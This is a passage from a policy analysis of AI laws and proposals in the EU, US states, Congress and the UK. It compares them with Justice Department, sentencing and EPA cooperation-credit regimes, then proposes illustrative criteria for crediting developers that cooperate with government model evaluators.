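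The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. It must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. If it imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. It will take several decided cases to show how much signing the EU's code of practice helps a developer.

### California, New York and Illinois

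California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require government testing. When a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators took part. The developer does not have to name the evaluators or say when they had access or which version they tested. Google could have satisfied such a rule for Gemini 2.5 Pro without revealing when UK AISI received the model.

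SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how a developer manages them, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose Heron's developer announced that a government had tested the model, without mentioning the extra training four days before release. If its engineers had good reason to think the change was trivial, the exception might protect the company, but if they had warned that the model might now be better at writing attack code, its defence would be much weaker. A regulator would need internal messages and test results to tell the two cases apart.

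California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The amount depends on how severe the violation was, and the law does not list cooperation as a factor. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed a federal testing agreement, but the state did not grant the request. State officials may accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's only for safety incidents, and only if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent.

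A voluntary promise can become enforceable under SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and penalises them for not following it. A developer that promised in its framework to give government evaluators every major model a month before release could face a penalty for delivering one late, while a competitor that made no such promise would not. This makes promises of cooperation more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

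New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, both take effect on January 1, 2027. Both resemble California's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). They give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and they raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. A developer's history can therefore count against it only if it has broken the law, and refusing a voluntary government test is not a violation in either state.

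Illinois will also require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors could check some facts in a cooperation record, especially if the developer's framework promised outside testing. But Illinois has no licensing system for them, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so a regulator would have to judge each auditor's competence and independence.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

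Congress has considered both voluntary and compulsory schemes. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It included a voluntary government programme for testing the large models on which other AI products are built. Neither the Future of Privacy Forum nor the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Trahan's office, describes any reward for taking part.

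The draft would also have required large developers to hire independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by CAISI's director, to audit them every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer the case to the attorney general, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times its later budget.

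The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. A measure to put CAISI into law passed the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which contains the safety rules for developers.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could demand unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems. It would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations. The Act would not require government testing and does not mention CAISI.

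These reports would create an official record of the developer's cooperation. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The verifier would also have a strong reason to document what the developer failed to fix. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

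The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation for denying a verifier access, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a developer withheld its records for ten days, a court could impose anything up to $10 million. The bill lists no factors for setting the amount, so a company that quickly admitted a mistake might pay much less than one that deliberately hid its records, but no provision guarantees that.

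The bill is in one way clearer than California's law on claims about testing. It would require a developer's report on a new model to disclose how far the developer used third parties to assess the model, and it would bar the developer from knowingly giving a false impression about this. It has a good-faith exception similar to California's. But the ban covers only the formal report, so it would not apply to a misleading claim about government testing in an interview or on social media.

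### When the government could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

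A first order could last at most 45 days. The developer could request a hearing, where the department would have to show adequate evidence and share the information it relied on. A final order would need written reasons and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them.

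Cooperation has no formal role in this process. A developer with a long testing record would get the same notice, hearing and conditions as one with none. It might still benefit, because evaluators who already knew its systems could help it fix a fault sooner. This is close to what supporters of compulsory testing want.

These rules would have put Anthropic in a much stronger position in June 2026. The department could still have acted without warning, but it would have had to give its reasons for the suspension and explain in writing why it could not wait. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason.

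Officials might avoid the rule by giving a different reason for limiting a model. The June directive cited national security, which covers much more than the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. An informal request like the one OpenAI received for GPT-5.6 could also be hard to challenge. The rule covers any official action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, but a developer would have to sue officials whose goodwill it wants.

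Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026, would let the Commerce Department halt a model for imminent catastrophic risk only with a court's approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model without that approval, and courts generally could not review the first order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Anthropic's version would give a developer more protection from a hostile official, but could leave a dangerous model in use while the court considered the case. No reported provision of the draft rewards or penalises cooperation with government evaluators.

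### A compulsory test with a minimum penalty

The clearest proposal for compulsory government testing is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them. Developers would also have to hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not comply would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

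A minimum penalty, unlike a maximum, limits how much regulators can lower a fine to reward cooperation. Suppose two developers each break the rule for ten days, one through an honest mistake that it reports at once and the other to hide a test result. Under the Energy Department bill, both would owe at least $10 million if the government pursued them. Under a law with a maximum of $1 million a day, the honest developer could pay $500,000 and the dishonest one the full $10 million. The minimum makes refusal expensive even if officials are timid, but it also gives a company less reason to admit a mistake.

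None of these federal proposals was law in early December 2026. The Energy Department bill does not appear to have left committee, and Anthropic was still circulating its draft as a proposal. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame, et al., 2026).

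Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal law. The July text would override nearly all state rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports for developers, which would remove most of the state powers that an attorney general could now use to give developers credit for cooperation.

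### The United Kingdom's missing statute

UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, delay a release or fine a developer. It is part of a government department and gets access to models by agreement with developers. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have introduced such a bill.

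British regulators therefore have no frontier AI law under which to reward or punish a developer for how it deals with UK AISI. No regulator could penalise a developer just because it stopped giving the institute its models. The data protection regulator and others can still enforce the laws they oversee against AI companies, and may consider how a company cooperated with their own investigations.

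Parliament could require developers to give the institute access and let another body punish refusals, so the institute would not have to become a regulator. This would keep the evaluators somewhat separate from enforcement, though developers would still worry about who received the results.

### Where regulators can give credit now

The European Commission has the clearest legal basis for giving developers credit for cooperation. It must consider a developer's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine, and it can choose to inspect signatories less. It can withhold those benefits from a company that has not signed. But it can order urgent interim measures, such as blocking a model, only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, so a poor cooperation record would not be enough.

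In California, the attorney general can decide whether to sue and what settlement to accept. For example, if a developer published a misleading account of its testing but then corrected it and helped evaluators repeat the tests, the attorney general could seek $200,000 instead of $1 million. From January, the attorneys general of New York and Illinois will have similar discretion to seek less than the maximum penalty. None of the three could use this discretion to protect a developer from lawsuits by injured people.

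Government buyers may have more freedom. Within the limits of procurement law, federal and state agencies could make testing a condition of some contracts and reject developers that refused it. Even the July text of the FRONTIER Act would preserve states' power to set rules for the AI systems they buy. But an agency could not lawfully use testing as a pretext to punish a company for criticising the government. Judge Lin viewed one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic as punishment of this kind.

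American officials have no comparable authority to make cooperation a condition of release. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise a licensing requirement, and the state laws do not create one. Officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June, but that does not show they could lawfully restrict a model just because its developer declined a voluntary test.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Is government testing required? | Does cooperation count? | Who decides? |
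|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Only when the Commission requests access | Code commitments count, with no stated direction; refusing access can bring a fine | European Commission, with review by the Court of Justice |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | In force; high-risk duties postponed | Not for general-purpose models | Yes, for remedying a violation and limiting its effects | National authorities |
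| California, SB 53 | In force | No | Not listed; outside evaluators' role must be disclosed | Attorney general and courts |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | Not listed; repeat violations raise the maximum penalty | Attorney general and courts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | No; private audits required | Not listed; repeat violations raise the maximum penalty | Attorney general and courts |
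| Great American AI Act | Draft, since split into separate bills | No; voluntary programme | No known reward; licensed verifiers must have access | CAISI, attorneys general and courts |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee; under revision | No; licensed private verifiers for the largest developers | No credit listed; denying verifiers access can bring a penalty | Commerce Department, attorneys general and courts |
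| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Not passed | Yes, by the Energy Department | Refusal costs at least $1 million a day | Energy Department and courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulating; not law | No known requirement | No known provision | A federal court, for orders halting a model |
| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute | No; access by agreement | No rule | No regulator has this role |

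## Criteria for credit and for penalties

No AI law specifies how much credit a developer should get for cooperating. American judges, prosecutors and environmental officials have had written rules on credit for cooperation for years, though mostly for companies that have already broken a law.

### A fine calculated from points

Federal judges use the Sentencing Guidelines for organisations, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), to calculate some corporate criminal fines. The judge starts with a base fine, which is normally the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offence, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

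The judge then works out a culpability score. Every company starts with 5 points. It gets more if, for example, senior managers took part in the offence or the company had recently committed a similar one, and fewer if it cooperated. The score determines two multipliers, which give the lowest and highest fine in the range. For a company with a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, the results are:

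| What the company did | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed the investigation | 8 | 1.6 and 3.2 | $16–32 million |
| Did not cooperate | 5 | 1.0 and 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 3 | 0.6 and 1.2 | $6–12 million |
| Also reported the offence promptly, before the government was about to find it | 0 | 0.05 and 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

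At the bottom of the range, cooperating after getting caught saves the company $4 million, while reporting the offence first saves $9.5 million. The judge also adds to the fine any gain the company has not paid back. If the company kept $4 million from the offence, it would owe at least $4.5 million even with the best score.

These multipliers come from the November 2025 manual. The U.S. Sentencing Commission sent Congress amendments that were due to take effect on November 1, 2026 (*Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts*, 2026), so newer cases may have different outcomes.

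Judges applied the fine rules to 36 organisations in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Fifteen got credit for cooperating and accepting responsibility, and another 14 got credit only for accepting responsibility. The count leaves out companies that avoided conviction through an agreement with prosecutors, and those companies probably include many of the most cooperative ones.

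### When prosecutors decline to prosecute

Cooperation can also help a company avoid criminal charges altogether. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except certain antitrust cases. As Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains, the department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily disclosed its misconduct, cooperated fully and fixed the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as severe harm. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct and compensate victims.

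According to National Law Review's *The DOJ's First "Near-Miss" Resolution*, a company discloses misconduct voluntarily only if the Department of Justice does not already know about it and the company had no existing duty to disclose it. The company must also come forward reasonably promptly and before an imminent threat of discovery.

A company that reports in good faith but misses one of these requirements can still get a "near miss" agreement. Prosecutors normally agree not to prosecute and take 50% to 75% off the low end of the Guidelines range. If that range were $6–12 million, the company would pay $1.5–3 million.

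The department announced its first near-miss agreement in October 2026. Employees of a Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, had sold its products to a Russian weapons manufacturer. The company was still investigating when a journalist contacted it, and it told the department just days before the article came out. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), that was too late for prosecutors to decline the case, but they gave weight to the company's earlier investigations. The company paid a fine of about $488,000 and forfeited the same amount. Despite the credit it received from prosecutors, it also paid a separate $1.5 million penalty to the Treasury Department.

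### The EPA's nine conditions

Under the Audit Policy that Toffel, Short and Stafford studied, the EPA (2000) will waive the whole punitive, or "gravity-based", part of a civil penalty if the company meets nine conditions:

1. It found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system.
2. No law, permit or settlement already required the monitoring that revealed it.
3. The company disclosed it promptly, normally within 21 days.
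4. It did so before the government or another outsider was likely to discover the violation.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired the harm.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The violation was not a repeat.
8. It caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an existing order or agreement.
9. The company cooperated with the EPA.

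A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction in the part of the penalty that exceeds what it saved by breaking the rule. It still owes the savings in full. If the penalty is $900,000 and the savings are $200,000, a company that met all nine conditions would pay $200,000, and one that found the violation by accident but met the other eight would pay $375,000.

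Most of these conditions are easier to check than whether a company was helpful overall. An official can compare two dates or ask whether a permit already required the monitoring.

### How consistently officials apply such rules

Written rules still leave officials a lot of discretion. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces how the Justice Department's policy changed. Under the 2023 version, companies with aggravating circumstances had to disclose "immediately" and provide "extraordinary" cooperation to get a presumption that prosecutors would drop the case, but the policy defined neither word. It also allowed up to 50% off the fine for companies that cooperated without a timely, voluntary disclosure. No such company that settled a foreign-bribery case under that version got the full 50%, even when its cooperation would almost certainly have earned the maximum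 under earlier versions.

The definition of a repeat offender has also changed. A company convicted of similar misconduct eight years earlier would have counted as one under the department's 2022 guidance but not under the May 2025 policy. Since March 2026 it counts again. A company deciding whether to confess cannot be sure which definition will apply when its case ends.

Subject to Inquiry (2025) criticized the May 2025 version for leaving timeliness, aggravating circumstances and full cooperation unclear. The Washington Times (2026) reported that local federal prosecutors still have latitude in judging these matters under the 2026 policy. Even the first near-miss agreement lasts three years, although the policy calls for fewer than three.

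Lawyers who advise companies wrote some of these criticisms, and different facts can justify different results. But the Justice Department has handled corporate disclosures for decades and still struggles to make its credit predictable, so an AI regulator that oversees a handful of developers should keep its rules narrower.

The EPA may have the opposite problem. Roughly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused credit because of serious harm or danger fewer than 12 times, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. Companies with dangerous violations may rarely disclose them, which would fit the earlier finding that most disclosures concerned paperwork.

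### Illustrative criteria for AI testing

The criteria below are illustrative, and no government has adopted them. They assume that testing is voluntary and that a regulator can inspect and fine developers under some other law. The percentages are starting points for debate.

| Question | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| What earns credit? | For each major model, the developer gives evaluators access at least 30 days before public release, supplies a working version without safeguards, signs a complete list of its own tests for dangerous capabilities, and fixes serious faults in time for evaluators to retest the version it releases |
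| How much? | Half as many routine paperwork inspections, a written warning before any fine for a first minor violation, and 20% off other fines. A developer that promptly reports its own violation, before the regulator is likely to find it, gets 50% off instead |
| What forfeits it? | Lying to evaluators, secretly weakening the model they test, hiding a test result, or releasing a model despite an unresolved warning of serious danger |
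| What can it never excuse? | A dangerous model, serious harm, or profits from a violation. It also does not protect the developer from lawsuits by injured people |
| When does it expire? | Twelve months after the release that earned it, or immediately if the developer releases another major model without offering it for testing. A developer that forfeits credit cannot earn it again for three years |

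The developer has to meet all four conditions because some of them, such as early access to a finished product, are so easy to meet that regulators would learn little about the developer from them alone. Credit starts at zero, as in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the May 2025 text on which the current policy builds. A developer would get no credit for signing an agreement until it had handed over a model.

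The regulator could raise the ordinary fine so that the discount doesn't weaken deterrence. If $10 million is just enough to deter a violation, the regulator could set the ordinary fine at $12.5 million, which a 20% discount would reduce to $10 million for cooperative developers. But developers that stayed out of testing would pay more than deterrence required, and a legal maximum such as California's $1 million could make the increase impossible.

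The larger reduction for self-reporting follows Kaplow and Shavell's formula, under which a 50% reduction is about right for a violation that the regulator had a 50% chance of discovering anyway. A developer gets only the larger of the two discounts, much as the Guidelines apply only the largest reduction for cooperation. If the discounts were combined, a developer with a good testing record could deliberately violate the rules and face only a small penalty.

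The credit expires quickly because a company can replace its managers and its models within a year. Workplaces in OSHA's programme sometimes kept their privileges after they stopped deserving them.

### Three invented developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies, and each has to publish a yearly safety report. The ordinary fine for publishing it late is $1 million.

Alder met all four conditions for its last two models, and evaluators found no serious fault in the versions it released. When it publishes its report ten days late, it gets a warning. If it is late again the next year while it still has credit, it pays $800,000, or $500,000 if it promptly reports the lapse before the regulator is likely to notice. Evaluators still test Alder's next model as thoroughly as any other developer's.

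Birch has been just as open. Evaluators find that its new model can help a novice make a nerve agent despite its filters. The regulator should delay the release if the law allows it, regardless of Birch's record. But Birch keeps the credit it has already earned, because its openness allowed evaluators to find the danger. It can earn more by fixing the fault and letting them retest the model.

If Birch instead released the model despite the warning and made $30 million before the regulator stopped the release, Birch would lose its credit. For any violation involved, it would have to give up the $30 million and pay the full fine.

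The case is harder if the evaluators miss the danger and an attacker exploits it after release. The regulator should restrict the model at once. It could fine Birch only if Birch had broken a rule, and it should not reduce the fine if the violation caused serious harm. Birch could show a court its testing record as evidence that it had taken care, but the record would not block a victim's lawsuit.

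Cedar refuses testing and has had no known incidents in three major releases. Because testing is voluntary, the regulator cannot fine Cedar for refusing. Cedar gets the ordinary number of inspections and pays the full $1 million fine for a late report.

Cedar's clean history is only weak evidence that it is careful. Suppose careful developers have a serious incident after 10% of releases and careless ones after 20%. A careful developer has about a 73% chance of getting through three releases without a serious incident, and a careless developer has about a 51% chance. If Cedar was equally likely to be either, its clean history raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to only about 59%. The regulator would learn more by attacking the safeguards of Cedar's public models, and it should take good results into account when deciding where to send inspectors.

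### Protecting developers that cooperate

These criteria would work best if testing were partly separated from enforcement. The regulator could act on an imminent danger but could not fine a developer for a past violation that it learned about only through voluntary testing. It could still punish the developer if it found the violation independently, as the FAA can when a controller reports a pilot. To prevent arguments about what it already knew, the regulator could make a dated record of its evidence before opening the evaluators' file. The protection should not cover crimes, lies to evaluators or the release of a model after a warning.

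Since testing would then expose fewer punishable violations, the general discount should stay small. The exception for imminent danger should be narrow, and any order issued under it should be temporary, as in the FRONTIER Act.

The regulator should also give written reasons whenever it grants, refuses or withdraws credit. The Justice Department's 2026 policy requires prosecutors to include enough information in their agreements to explain the amount of cooperation credit. It also directs them to inform companies whether they qualify "as soon as practicable". An AI developer needs a similarly early answer because it has to decide how much access to give before it launches a model. Reasons that describe an unpatched flaw would have to go in a confidential annex.

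Written reasons make an appeal possible. The developer should be able to appeal a refusal to someone outside the office that made the decision, and eventually to a court. If an order blocks a release, holding a hearing within days matters more than holding a more thorough one a year later. The order should normally stay in force while the appeal is pending if the evidence of danger is strong.

A regulator should not penalize a developer for giving a model to an allied government's evaluator, or for withholding one because its own government asked it to. Anthropic faced this situation with UK AISI in September 2026. The regulator would need a published list of allied evaluators, and a developer that withholds a model should have to produce the request and offer an alternative, such as testing in its home country. Similarly, the May 2025 Justice Department text requires companies that say foreign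 law prevents them from handing over documents to prove it and suggest other legal ways to get the evidence.

Developers also need to know whether one agency will give them credit for cooperating with another. Under the Justice Department's policy, a report made only to a regulatory agency generally does not count as a voluntary disclosure. In October 2026 the department and the health department's inspector general partly fixed this for health care fraud. A company can now make one disclosure to prosecutors and be eligible for benefits under both agencies' programmes, according to Mayer Brown's *DOJ And HHS-OIG Announce Coordinated Self-Disclosure Policy For Criminal Health Care Fraud* (2026). AI regulators could agree to accept the same certificate from an evaluator, although each would still decide what credit to give.

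### Small developers and open-weight models

A small company may ask for testing and never receive it. The Justice Department's 2026 policy tells prosecutors to consider a company's size, sophistication and financial condition when judging its cooperation. In *What the DOJ's Corporate Enforcement Policy Means for Small Businesses*, Martin, Danilewitz and Schroeder still advise smaller businesses to be cautious about reporting themselves.

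For AI, a regulator should at least neither credit nor penalize a small developer that applied for testing in time but didn't get a place, so that the developer doesn't look like Cedar. The regulator could also accept an independent laboratory's tests if evaluators repeated a sample of them. Public money could pay for the laboratory's tests.

Giving developers full credit just for applying would invite bluffing. Suppose the credit is worth $50,000 to a small company, and evaluators choose a quarter of applicants at random. A careless developer could apply, keep the credit if it wasn't chosen and withdraw if it was. Bluffing would be unprofitable on average only if withdrawing cost more than $150,000, perhaps through a deposit that the evaluator returned to everyone else. Many small companies could not spare that much cash, so neutral treatment is the better default.

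Open-weight models need different rules because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. A promise to fix faults after release is therefore worth little. Credit should depend on evaluators testing the model without safeguards and the developer resolving any serious danger before releasing the weights.

Checking the released model is easier, since anyone can download the files and compare their fingerprint with the one in the evaluator's certificate. The original developer should not lose credit if another company later retrains the model and makes it more dangerous. But evaluators should try some cheap retraining before release, because an attacker could do the same afterward.

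### What each position could accept

People who support credit, compulsory testing or separation could all accept written reasons, a right of appeal, penalties for lying to evaluators and protection for developers that work with an allied government. They could also agree that regulators should never allow the release of a dangerous model because its developer has a good record.

Supporters of credit could accept most of the other criteria, including the expiry date, but they might find the rewards too small. In 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state regulation, which would be worth far more to a large developer than 20% off an occasional fine.

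Supporters of compulsory testing would turn the four conditions for earning credit into legal duties. Access would then earn no credit because it would be required, just as the Justice Department gives companies no voluntary-disclosure credit for reports they already had to make. Supporters could keep the reduction for self-reporting and let repeat violations raise a fine. They would reject Cedar's right to refuse, and many would want regulators to be able to punish violations that the tests revealed.

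Supporters of separation would welcome the limits on punitive use of test results but object to giving the regulator a cooperation record. They might tolerate a public certificate listing only dates and types of access, if it did not affect fines or inspections. They would find the exception for imminent danger hardest to accept, especially if the officials who could block a model also supervised its evaluators.
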